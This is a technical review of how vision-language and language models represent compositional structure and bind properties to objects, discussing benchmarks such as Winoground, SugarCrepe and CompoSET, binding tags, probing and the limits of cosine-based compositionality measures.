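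CLIP scored 30.75% on the text test and 10.5% on the image test, and its group score was 8%. The best group score among the other models was 14.5%. People had a group score of 85.5%, although they saw only one picture and one caption at a time.

Some items are hard for reasons other than arrangement. All ten people who rated the caption "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" thought it fitted both pictures, including the one where the child looks at someone *through* the glass.

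### Why word order hardly matters in training

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, built a much larger test, with more than 50,000 items. In one part, a model is given a picture and chooses between two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", so chance is 50%. CLIP got 56% right for spatial relations, 61% for verbs, and 62% when the captions swapped the properties of two objects. BLIP, another model, got 88% on properties but was close to chance on verbs, and gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%.

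The likely cause is the training task. CLIP learned to pick out the right caption for each picture from a large batch. A batch that contains "the horse is eating the grass" will almost never contain the same words in another order, so CLIP can find the right caption just by recognising a horse and some grass. Yuksekgonul and colleagues checked this on two standard collections of pictures and captions. When they shuffled the words of the captions, or cut the pictures into pieces and rearranged them, most models still found nearly as many correct matches.

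To fix this, they added captions with rearranged words to the training data as wrong answers. This raised scores a great deal, but a flaw in the tests made the improvement look larger than it was.

### Passing without looking at the picture

Anyone can reject a caption that says grass is eating a horse without seeing the picture. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tried two programs that were given only the captions. One estimated how plausible a sentence was, and the other checked its grammar. On 9 of 10 tasks from existing tests, these programs beat the best of 17 CLIP models. Winoground does not have this weakness, because each of its captions is correct for one of the two pictures.

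Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write more natural wrong captions. For a picture of a man swinging a tennis racket while a group of people watches, the wrong caption has the group swinging the racket while the man watches. They then selected items so that neither text-only program could do better than chance (50%). The wording may still contain other clues, since the selection only guarantees that these two programs fail.

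On the resulting test, the original CLIP model identified 91% of wrong captions in which one object had been replaced by another, but only 61% when two objects had been swapped and 64% when two properties had been swapped. On these two kinds of swap, the best results by any of the 17 models were 67% and 75%, while people got 99% and 100%.

Training on captions with swapped words also looked much less effective on SugarCrepe. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same pictures, it raised accuracy from 69% to 94% on the older kind of swap, but only from 71% to 76% on SugarCrepe's swaps. Most of the apparent gain on the older swaps had come from learning to spot odd sentences.

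Even a real gain on SugarCrepe can come mainly from recognising single parts better, rather than from combining them better. *Where Does Composition Break?* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recognise single parts by replacing a part in short captions such as "There is a dark brown sofa", then made the same replacements in longer captions. One method of training CLIP on difficult wrong captions raised its SugarCrepe score from 81% to 87% and its accuracy on single parts from 69.5% to 72.6%, but the share of that accuracy lost in longer captions grew from 2.3% to 3.7%. This loss does not directly measure binding, because the captions replace parts instead of rearranging them.

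### Models of 2025 and 2026

The two photographs in a Winoground item usually show quite different scenes, so a model may succeed or fail because of something unrelated to the captions. In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) used an image generator to change one thing in a picture and leave the rest alone. On average, 8% of the pixels differ. The 1,776 items include changes to one object, such as a red tin that becomes blue, and swaps of colour between two objects.

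The table gives group scores in per cent. Delisle and Perona measured the dual encoders on both tests. The GPT-4.1 score comes from Zhu, Zhang and Tang's *Test-Time Matching* (2025).

| | Winoground | CompoSET |
|---|---|---|
| chance | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| CLIP B/32, dual encoder | 7.5 | 4.4 |
| SigLIP-2 SO400M, dual encoder | 15.2 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.8 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 42.5 (200 items) |
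| people | 85.5 | – |

None of the 22 dual encoders that Delisle and Perona tested scored above chance on CompoSET. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which process picture and text together, did far better, but two smaller models of this kind, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored only 12% and 13%. Three of these models chose between two options at a time, so their scores are only roughly comparable with those of the encoders. The order of the options can also affect the score. Gemini picked the correct picture 76.5% of the time when it came first and 30% when it came second. Delisle and Perona did not test the strongest models of late 2026, so 42.5% is not the limit of what current systems can do.

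The swaps show the problem with binding most clearly. The dual encoders scored between 17% and 52% when one object changed colour, but 21 of the 22 scored 5.8% or less when two objects exchanged colours. The exception, DreamLIP, had trained on detailed descriptions of each picture and reached 18.6%.

### What a score below chance means

These low scores do not support Delisle and Perona's conclusion that the encoders systematically prefer the wrong assignment of colours. The chance level of 16.7% assumes four random scores, but an encoder's scores are not random. If an encoder ignores arrangement, it gives both captions almost the same score with any given picture, so whichever picture fits the words slightly better gets the higher score with both captions. Such an encoder fails nearly every item without preferring the wrong pairing.

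An encoder that does register the arrangement can fail in the same way. Suppose the four cosines are:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| picture 1 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| picture 2 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Each picture scores higher with its own caption than with the other caption. The item still fails because picture 1 has a higher cosine than picture 2 with both captions, including caption 2.

Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, found a way to remove this effect. They take the average of the two caption vectors and subtract from each picture's vector the component that points in that direction. Because the caption vectors have equal length, their average is at right angles to their difference:

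(c₁ + c₂) · (c₁ − c₂) = |c₁|² − |c₂|² = 0

The subtraction therefore doesn't change which caption scores higher for each picture. If both pictures score higher with their own captions, the item now passes the image test too, so the group score rises to match the text score. CLIP's group score on Winoground rose from 9% to 31%, and the scores of four other dual encoders rose by 21 to 27 points.

The improvement is smaller than it looks. After the subtraction, an item passes if CLIP scores the right caption higher for each of the two pictures. Guessing would achieve this 25% of the time, so CLIP has gone from well below the original chance level to slightly above the new one. The method also needs both captions in advance. Subtracting the average of two unrelated captions lowered the group score to 7%.

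Zhu and colleagues changed the scoring rule instead. Under their rule, an item is correct if the two right pairings have a higher total score than the two wrong ones. In the example above, the totals are 0.57 and 0.55, so the item is correct. GPT-4.1's score on Winoground rose from 69.75% to 91.38%, which they describe as the first result to surpass human performance. But chance under this rule is 50%, and the human score of 85.5% comes from the stricter rule. People would probably also do better if they knew that each caption belonged to exactly one picture.

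### Missing or misaligned?

Poor matching could mean that CLIP's vectors do not record the arrangement, or that they record it in a way the cosine cannot use. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that the first problem is unavoidable. Their proof has three steps:

1. The vector for a picture of two objects should be close to the vectors for each object and far from all the others. The vector that does this best is the sum of the two, scaled to length 1.
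2. Giving an object a property should move its vector slightly towards the vector for that property. A red car is then roughly car + red.
3. A red car with a black ball is therefore car + red + ball + black, and so is a black car with a red ball.

The proof's weak point is its first step, which uses the vector closest of all to the objects a picture shows. Kang and colleagues only require the picture to be closer to those objects than to others, so a slightly worse vector can also meet the requirement. For example, an encoder could add a small amount ε in an otherwise unused direction for one arrangement of the objects and −ε for the other, in both pictures and captions. Before rescaling, the dot product between a picture and its correct caption is then 2ε² higher than with the wrong one, and the objects remain recognisable. The proof therefore shows that exact sums lose the arrangement,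 but not that every embedding with a cosine score must do so.

The vectors from trained CLIP models contain much of the information about which colour belongs to which object. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, trained a separate linear probe for each kind of object, for example to read the colour of the cube from the vector for a scene with a cube and a sphere. The probes chose among eight colours and were tested on pairings of colour and object that were absent from their training. They were right 96% of the time for images and 100% for captions. But when CLIP matched a picture with one of two captions that differed only in which object had which colour, it was right 56% of the time.

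A vector that records only which two colours are present already allows a correct guess half the time, so the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight colours is the wrong baseline. Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to recognise properties without linking them to objects, and probes of these encoders still reached 66% for images and 85% for captions. CLIP does clearly better than this, although the margin for captions is modest.

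The arrangement can be present in both vectors and still have no effect on the cosine. In the example with ε, suppose picture vectors encode the arrangement in one direction and caption vectors encode it in a perpendicular one. The arrangement then adds nothing to their dot product. Koishigarina and colleagues found something close to this. On three sets of scenes, the weights of the image probes and caption probes had cosines of only 0.09 to 0.20. They then trained a single matrix to multiply the caption vectors, without changing CLIP. The cosines rose to between 0.65 and 0.78, and accuracy on new items in the colour test rose from 58% to 95%.

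The matrix helped less with real photographs, raising accuracy on SugarCrepe's swaps from 62% to 74%, about as much as retraining the whole model on rearranged captions did. Misalignment therefore explains nearly all of the failure in simple scenes with two objects, but probably not in more complicated ones. The accuracy of the image probes fell from about 90% to about 60% as the number of objects grew.

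### Tags that link names to facts

Language models have to solve the same problem with text alone. Given "Alice lives in the capital city of France. Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand", a model can answer questions about Bob only if it keeps track of who goes with which country. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence that models do this by adding a matching pair of tags, which they call binding ID vectors, to the vectors for a name and its country:

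vector at "Alice" = Alice + a₁, vector at "France" = France + b₁

vector at "Bob" = Bob + a₂, vector at "Thailand" = Thailand + b₂

When a question mentions Bob, the model can look for the country whose tag matches his. Unlike a tensor product, this scheme does not multiply the filler by anything. The tags also do not encode anything about people or countries, so the same tags can link any two items.

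Feng and Steinhardt tested this by changing the model's internal vectors. They estimated the difference between a₁ and a₂ by averaging over many prompts, so that the particular names cancelled out. Adding this difference to Alice's vector and subtracting it from Bob's should swap their tags, and the model then tended to answer as if they had swapped countries. Random vectors did not work as tags, but vectors on the line through two working tags often did. The model also confused nearby tags more easily than distant ones. These interventions show that the model uses the tags to produce its answers, which a probe could not show.

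The scheme works because a language model keeps a separate vector for each word. Adding up all four vectors above gives the same total whether Alice is in France or in Thailand:

Alice + Bob + France + Thailand + a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂

A model could therefore answer every question about Alice and Bob correctly even if an embedding made by averaging its word vectors contained no information about who lives where. In practice, later layers may mix information between words and so leave some trace of the pairing in the average, but the tags alone would not.

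Later work found that such tags are only part of the explanation. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examines nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. If a prompt lists many people and countries and then asks who lives in Thailand, a model could find the answer in three ways:

- by position, as the name in the same place in the list as Thailand
- by content, as the name that goes with the word "Thailand"
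- by a pointer that leads directly to the name itself

Position worked well for pairs near the beginning or end of a prompt but was unreliable in the middle, where the models relied more on the other two. In experiments with only two or three pairs, every pair is near the beginning or end, so position would look more important than it is in longer texts.

### Places as tags

Models that answer questions about pictures usually pass the output of an image encoder to a language model. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested such models with a task from research on human vision. In a picture full of green spheres and red cubes, the model has to say whether there is also a red sphere. Detecting red and spheres separately is not enough, because the picture contains both whether or not there is a red sphere.

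Koishigarina and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP as its image encoder, did poorly on this task. But when they trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in the picture. So at least some of the information was available to the language model, which either lost it or did not use it. More generally, *Formalizing the Binding Problem* notes that models make more mistakes about which features belong to which object when a scene is cluttered or its objects share features.

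These models also seem to use an object's place in the picture as its tag. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found spatial indices that do not depend on what the object is. To name the colour of a circle, a model would find the circle's place and then look up the colour there. Assouel and colleagues traced binding errors directly to failures in this process. The language models that Feng and Steinhardt studied confused similar tags, so if nearby places have similar tags, that could also explain why cluttered scenes are difficult.

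*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that information about the order of objects comes mainly from the image encoder, with a weaker signal from the language model. Amplifying these signals corrected binding errors in natural images, so at least in those cases, the model had the right information but gave it too little weight.

### Comparing parts in their roles

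When items contain the same parts in different arrangements, a usable criterion based on shared parts has to compare the parts that fill the same role. "A cat on a person" is then more similar to "a cat on a sofa" than to "a person on a cat". Adding up word vectors gives the opposite order, because "a cat on a person" and "a person on a cat" contain the same words.

Dual encoders behave more like the sum. In CompoSET, all 22 did 16 to 36 points worse at detecting a swap of two objects' colours than a change to one object's colour. A swap changes two fillers instead of one, so it should be easier to detect if the encoders compared colours object by object.

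This makes the cosine between two whole embeddings a poor test of the criterion. CLIP's vectors for the original and edited pictures in CompoSET had an average cosine of 0.986, compared with 0.609 for unrelated scenes, so the cosine can be high even when a part has changed or moved. A better test would first read off the fillers, for example with one probe for the colour of the cube and another for the colour of the sphere, and then compare them across scenes. In a language model, the comparison also has to allow for the tags. Alice's vector contains a₁ if she appears first in a prompt and a₂ if she appears second, so her vector can differ between two prompts that contain the same information about her.

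## Why can a measurement of compositionality mislead?

"Law school" and "school law" contain the same words but mean different things. An embedding that mostly records which words are present will give them nearly the same vector. It can still do well in tests of phrase meaning, because phrases with similar meanings often share words. In *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, Yu and Ettinger (2020) checked how much of the apparent success of five language models from 2018 and 2019 came from this overlap.

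Yu and Ettinger used 3,345 pairs of short phrases that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. For example, "average person" and "ordinary citizen" got 0.724. On the full set, the cosines between the models' vectors matched the human ratings well, especially when a phrase's vector was the average of its word vectors. Yu and Ettinger then kept only the 410 pairs in which one phrase reverses the word order of the other. People still rated these pairs differently, giving 0.382 to "law school" and "school law" but 0.812 to "adult female" and "female adult". The models' correlations with the ratings fell sharply, often to about zero. Placing the phrases in full sentences helped, but the best correlation was still below 0.3.

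Averaging fixed word vectors would give every reversed pair a cosine of 1. A transformer adjusts each word's vector based on the surrounding words, so the cosines vary, but in these models the variation had little to do with meaning.

Yu and Ettinger also trained a classifier to recognise paraphrases from pairs of phrase vectors. Its accuracy was very high until they used only pairs that share exactly half their words. Accuracy then fell to slightly above chance (50%), and reached about 60% at best. For example, the classifier had to accept "telecommunications infrastructure" as a paraphrase of "communication infrastructure" and reject "data infrastructure". This result is harder to interpret than the correlations. Both candidates share "infrastructure" with the original, so the answer depends on whether "telecommunications" or "data" is closer in meaning to "communication". Good vectors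 for single words should help with that judgement, so the classifier may have been poor at comparing two vectors in such detail.

Later work found the same tendency in other models. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) reports a moderate to strong correlation between word overlap and cosine similarity in both English and Portuguese. Its longer English sentences, which averaged 23.4 words and shared over 91% of their words with the sentences they were compared with, had higher similarities than its five-word sentences, which shared over 60%. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that word overlap causes failures in language models both before and after they are trained to follow instructions, and traces these failures mainly to pretraining.

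Word content can also inflate scores for rebuilding a phrase from its parts. Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, predicted the embeddings of 823,000 phrases from the embeddings of their two halves. A weighted sum plus a constant vector usually worked best. For one version of BERT, the prediction was

"green eggs and ham" ≈ 12 × "green eggs" + 20 × "and ham" + constant

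The cosines between predicted and actual vectors were very high for most models, partly because the embeddings all point in similar directions. Liu and Neubig therefore divided each prediction's distance from the actual phrase by its distance from a random phrase. A ratio well below 1 means the parts help to predict the whole.

Liu and Neubig then asked three people to rate how much the meanings of about a thousand idioms and ordinary phrases come from their parts. In earlier collections, common phrases also tended to get higher ratings, so they matched each idiom with phrases of similar frequency and the same grammar. For example, they paired "sail under false colors" with "distribute among poor parishioners". The correlations between the ratings and the models' scores ranged from −0.05 to 0.19. If a model represents an idiom's words but not its meaning, the idiom's vector is easy to predict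 from its parts, so a high reconstruction score for an idiom can indicate that the model has missed its meaning.

### Regular codes with low scores

The meaning of "blue circle" is easy to build, because the phrase applies to whatever is both blue and a circle. "Good cook" is more complex, since a good cook need not be a good person. In *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020) call the first kind of combination trivial and more complex kinds non-trivial. They tested seven measures of compositionality on nine codes for coloured shapes: one trivially compositional, six non-trivially compositional, and two that assigned messages at random.

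For example, with five colours and five shapes, each numbered from 0 to 4, one of the non-trivial codes uses colour − shape + 4 as the first symbol of a message and colour + shape as the second.

| Item | Colour | Shape | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue square | 0 | 0 | 4, 0 |
| blue circle | 0 | 1 | 3, 1 |
| green square | 1 | 0 | 5, 1 |
| green circle | 1 | 1 | 4, 2 |

Anyone who knows the rule can recover the colour as (first + second − 4) / 2 and the shape as (second − first + 4) / 2. But the messages for the blue square and the blue circle share no symbol, while those for the blue square and the green circle both start with 4. Over all 25 items, topographic similarity is −0.35. Positional disentanglement is 0, because each symbol gives as much information about colour as about shape.

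Tree reconstruction error (TRE) does better here. In the version that Korbak and colleagues used, the vectors for the parts combine to give every possible symbol a score, and the symbol with the highest score is the prediction. Let x be the correct first symbol, colour − shape + 4, and give each symbol k the score

2kx − k² = x² − (k − x)²

This expression is highest when k = x. It is the sum of a term for the colour (2k × colour), a term for the shape (−2k × shape) and a constant, so adding one vector per part is enough to produce the code.

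Korbak and colleagues found that TRE was the only measure to give high scores to all six non-trivial codes. Most other measures detected only simple cases, such as a code that calls a circle "not box".

How well TRE works depends on the combining function. When Korbak and colleagues replaced addition with a small neural network, even the random codes looked compositional, and a code whose messages depended on context looked less compositional than it was. A flexible enough function can memorise a code, as Andreas had warned.

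Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Recursive Neural Networks with Bottlenecks Diagnose (Non-)Compositionality*, avoided choosing the function by hand. They compared two networks that process an expression from the bottom of its tree upwards. One of the networks can pass only limited information to the next level. This limit does little harm for ordinary arithmetic, because a network that has computed 5 + 3 needs to pass on only 8. They then added exceptions, in which a 0 in the right half of an expression stood for the expression's first number. The limited network did much worse on these, and the distance between the two networks' vectors helped to identify the exceptions. The method shows which expressions in a dataset depend on distant context, but it needs a tree for each expression.

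Another alternative, *Concept-Best-Matching* (2024), pairs each word of an invented language with the concept it fits best. This makes the score easier to interpret, but the code above would probably score poorly because none of its symbols stands for a single colour or shape.

### Simple properties take up more of the vector

A network can compute two properties equally well but represent one much more strongly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to answer two questions about a list of 32 binary numbers. The easy question was the value of one number, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new lists. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy property explained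 over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the answers, while the hard one explained only around 5%.

The order of learning explains part of the gap, which narrowed but did not close when the network learned the hard property first. A network can also compute a complex property in several ways, which may spread it over more directions. Properties that were rarer in the training data also explained less variance.

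The same bias affects colours and shapes. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to name an object's colour, texture and shape. A plain convolutional network represented colour most strongly, while a ResNet, which has shortcut connections between layers, represented shape most strongly. In a different task with three objects in each picture, both represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. So whether a network places the red square closer to the red circle or to the blue square may have little to do with how well it recognises colour or shape.

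To see the effect on cosines, suppose that colour explains 50% of the variance and shape 5%, as for the easy and hard properties above. Let each have two equally common values, let their directions be at right angles, and let all vectors have the same length after subtracting the average. If the remaining 45% is unrelated from one item to the next, the expected cosines are

- same colour, different shape: 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45
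- same shape, different colour: 0.05 − 0.50 = −0.45
- both different: −0.50 − 0.05 = −0.55

Sharing a colour raises the cosine by 1, while sharing a shape raises it by only 0.1. The shared-part criterion still holds on average, but in any one pair the other 45% could easily hide the effect of shape.

Comparisons between networks have the same problem. In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, two networks that had learned hard properties could look less similar to each other than to a network that had learned only easy ones. Using cosines instead of Euclidean distances did not remove the effect.

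A dominant property can also inflate R², the share of variation that sums of part-vectors reproduce. Suppose the red square is at (3, 1), the red circle at (3, −1), the blue square at (−3, −1) and the blue circle at (−3, 1). The first number gives the colour. But no single vector represents "square", because changing a circle to a square raises the second number by 2 for red items and lowers it by 2 for blue ones. The best additive fit ignores shape completely, yet

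R² = 1 − 4/40 = 0.9

because nearly all the variation is in colour.

### What the corrections repair

Whitening equalises the variance in every direction. In the last example, it divides the first number by 3, and R² falls to 1 − 4/8 = 0.5, below the average of 0.67 for four random vectors.

Simpler corrections deal with embeddings that all point in nearly the same direction. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, the median cosine between the embeddings of two arbitrary papers was 0.833. *Beyond coauthorship* subtracted the average embedding, removed the strongest remaining direction and rescaled each dimension, which lowered the median to −0.010. After this, a high cosine between two papers is informative. But the strongest direction may represent something real. In a collection of coloured shapes, for example, removing it might remove colour.

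Whitening has a similar drawback, because it also magnifies directions that contain mostly noise. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) measured this in a version of CLIP. Whitening reduced the leading directions' share of the norm, a measure of a vector's length, from 66% to 12%, so the many minor directions dominated. Uselis and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding the directions that their probes did not use, but the result depends on which properties they chose to probe.

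Some of the overlap that whitening removes is meaningful. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compared words' positions along directions in embeddings with people's ratings of the words, and found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7, which whitening lowered. This is probably because people's ratings are themselves correlated. For instance, if people tend to think of large things as strong, the directions for size and strength ought to overlap.

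Treating all directions as equally important, regardless of how much variance each explains, does not solve the problem either. In the network with one easy and one hard property, only two directions could affect the answers, so the measurement would mostly reflect noise.

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one tests how much of the structure comes from training. A linear probe could read Lampinen and colleagues' easy property from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, so a successful probe for that property is not evidence that a network learned it. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) ran the same search for interpretable features in trained and untrained language models. The trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84 and the untrained models between 0.60 and 0.68, where chance is 0.5. The paper attributes the untrained models' above-chance scores to similarities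 between input embeddings, which survive random processing.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that even untrained versions of 79 image networks shared some structure, although it differed strongly from that of trained networks. Two networks may therefore look alike partly because they processed the same images. But an untrained baseline cannot correct for the dominance of simple properties, because much of that dominance develops during training. In Lampinen and colleagues' network, the variance explained by the easy property kept growing long after the network had learned it.

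### Information that a network does not use

A probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use to produce its answers. This matters for Dhar and colleagues' comparison of probe results with task performance. The table gives their task scores out of 100, with F1 for AddOne, the task about added adjectives, and accuracy for CompComb, the task with words such as "turncoat". F1 combines how many cases of each answer a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that answer.

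| Models (billions of parameters) | AddOne, base | AddOne, instruction-tuned | AddOne, larger | CompComb, base | CompComb, instruction-tuned | CompComb, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 (7, 13) | 78.0 | 18.0 | 78.5 | 66.7 | 72.6 | 45.9 |
| CodeLlama (7, 13) | 78.5 | 75.4 | 54.9 | 95.6 | 71.1 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7, 14) | 77.6 | 20.9 | 12.6 | 77.0 | 73.3 | 71.1 |
| Gemma 2 (2, 9) | 78.5 | 29.6 | 59.8 | 77.0 | 73.3 | 45.2 |

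Scores often fell when models were larger or instruction-tuned, but the results from inside the models stayed above chance and, on AddOne, usually peaked in the middle layers. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably represent compositional information but do not reliably use it.

The AddOne scores are weak evidence for this. Three different models got exactly 78.49, and no model did better. A model would get this score by always giving the same answer on a test where that answer is right about 85% of the time:

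0.853 × (2 × 0.853 / 1.853) ≈ 0.785

In a third task, five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33, which a model would get by always giving the same answer if each answer were right half the time. If these models did give constant answers, LLaMA-2's fall from 78 to 18 may mean that instruction tuning changed its preferred answer rather than removing an ability. A probe that had learned only which answer was more common would also beat random guessing. The models are also small and old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

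Dhar and colleagues suggest activation patching as a next step. This method swaps internal activity between two inputs:

1. Run the model on one input, such as a picture of a blue circle, and record its activity at some layer.
2. Run it on another input, such as a red square, but replace the activity at that layer with the recorded activity.
3. See whether the answer changes.

If a probe can read the colour from the swapped activity but the answer stays the same, the model does not use that information at that point. Testing for separate parts requires swapping only some of the activity. In the simple code that puts the red square at (2, 2) and the blue circle at (0, 0), replacing only the first number turns (2, 2) into (0, 2), the code for a blue square. A network that uses the first number for colour should now answer "blue" and "square". Swapping the whole vector would make it answer "blue"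 and "circle" whether or not the vector had parts.

Lampinen and colleagues ran a related test on their network that answered two questions. For each property, they calculated the difference between the network's typical activity when the property was present and when it was absent. Adding or subtracting a multiple of this difference reversed the network's answer about that property for every item, and didn't affect the other answer unless the change was extremely large. The hard property needed a smaller change than the easy one, so its 5% of the variance was as important for its answer as the easy property's 50% was for the easy answer.

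*Break It Down* (2023) tests whether a network uses compositional structure by disabling part of the network. If one group of connections handles one part of a task, removing those connections should worsen performance on that part but not on the rest. In language tasks, networks that started from pretrained weights showed this pattern more reliably than networks trained from scratch, but pretraining made no clear difference in vision tasks.

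Such interventions show that a network uses a part, but not that the researcher has found every part it uses. Lampinen and colleagues point out in their 2025 article that researchers usually choose what to change by using methods that favour properties with high variance. A strong change to one mechanism can also overwhelm others that normally contribute to the answer.

A network could also use information that no simple probe can find. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data. Each step produces another encrypted result, so the computer can follow systematic rules while its representations look unstructured to anyone without the key. Such a system meets van Gelder's functional definition of compositionality. These calculations are slow, which may be one reason to expect trained networks to use simpler codes.

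### Scores that do not predict generalisation

Researchers often measure compositionality because they expect it to help networks handle new combinations. Experiments on emergent languages, which networks invent to solve a task together, have cast doubt on this. The review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) cites several papers in which such languages worked for new combinations without being even weakly compositional. *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022) describes training runs with low compositionality scores and good generalisation. It also discusses experiments in which researchers controlled the language directly and a non-compositional language sometimes worked better than a compositional one.

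These results seem to conflict with the finding of Uselis and colleagues that image networks with more additive embeddings recognise new combinations more accurately. This may be because the two lines of research measure different things. Measures designed for languages with one symbol per part can give a low score to a perfectly regular language, such as the code based on sums and differences. That code could even be better for some tasks. If the listener has to report colour + shape, it can read the answer from the second symbol, whereas with one symbol per part it would have to add the two values.

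The systems that read the representations also differ. Uselis and colleagues used linear probes, which can exploit only a simple arrangement of the vectors. They limit their theory to such probes because a sufficiently powerful model could memorise any code that gives each input a different vector. In a communication game, the listener is a neural network that learns alongside the speaker and may learn to decipher a complicated code. Additive structure could therefore be important for a linear probe but unnecessary for a listener.

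This explanation has limits. Korbak and colleagues trained neural network listeners on 80% of the combinations in each of their codes and tested them on the rest. The listeners still did badly on new messages in five of the six non-trivial codes. Korbak and colleagues suggest that the listeners were too small. The listeners also had to learn a fixed code, while in most communication games the speaker can adapt its language to what the listener learns easily.

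A high score may also predict successful generalisation more reliably than a low score predicts failure. Uselis and colleagues prove that, for properties with two values and under their training assumptions, additive embeddings with right angles between properties are enough for linear classifiers to generalise. Additive structure could likewise be enough for a listener, but other structures could work too. Languages with high scores would then nearly always generalise, while those with low scores might or might not, so the correlation across languages could be weak. It could be stronger among image networks because they differ more in overall quality. Uselis and colleagues included an untrained network, which was among the lowest on both additivity and accuracy, whereas researchers who study emergent languages mostly compare pairs of networks that have already learned to communicate.
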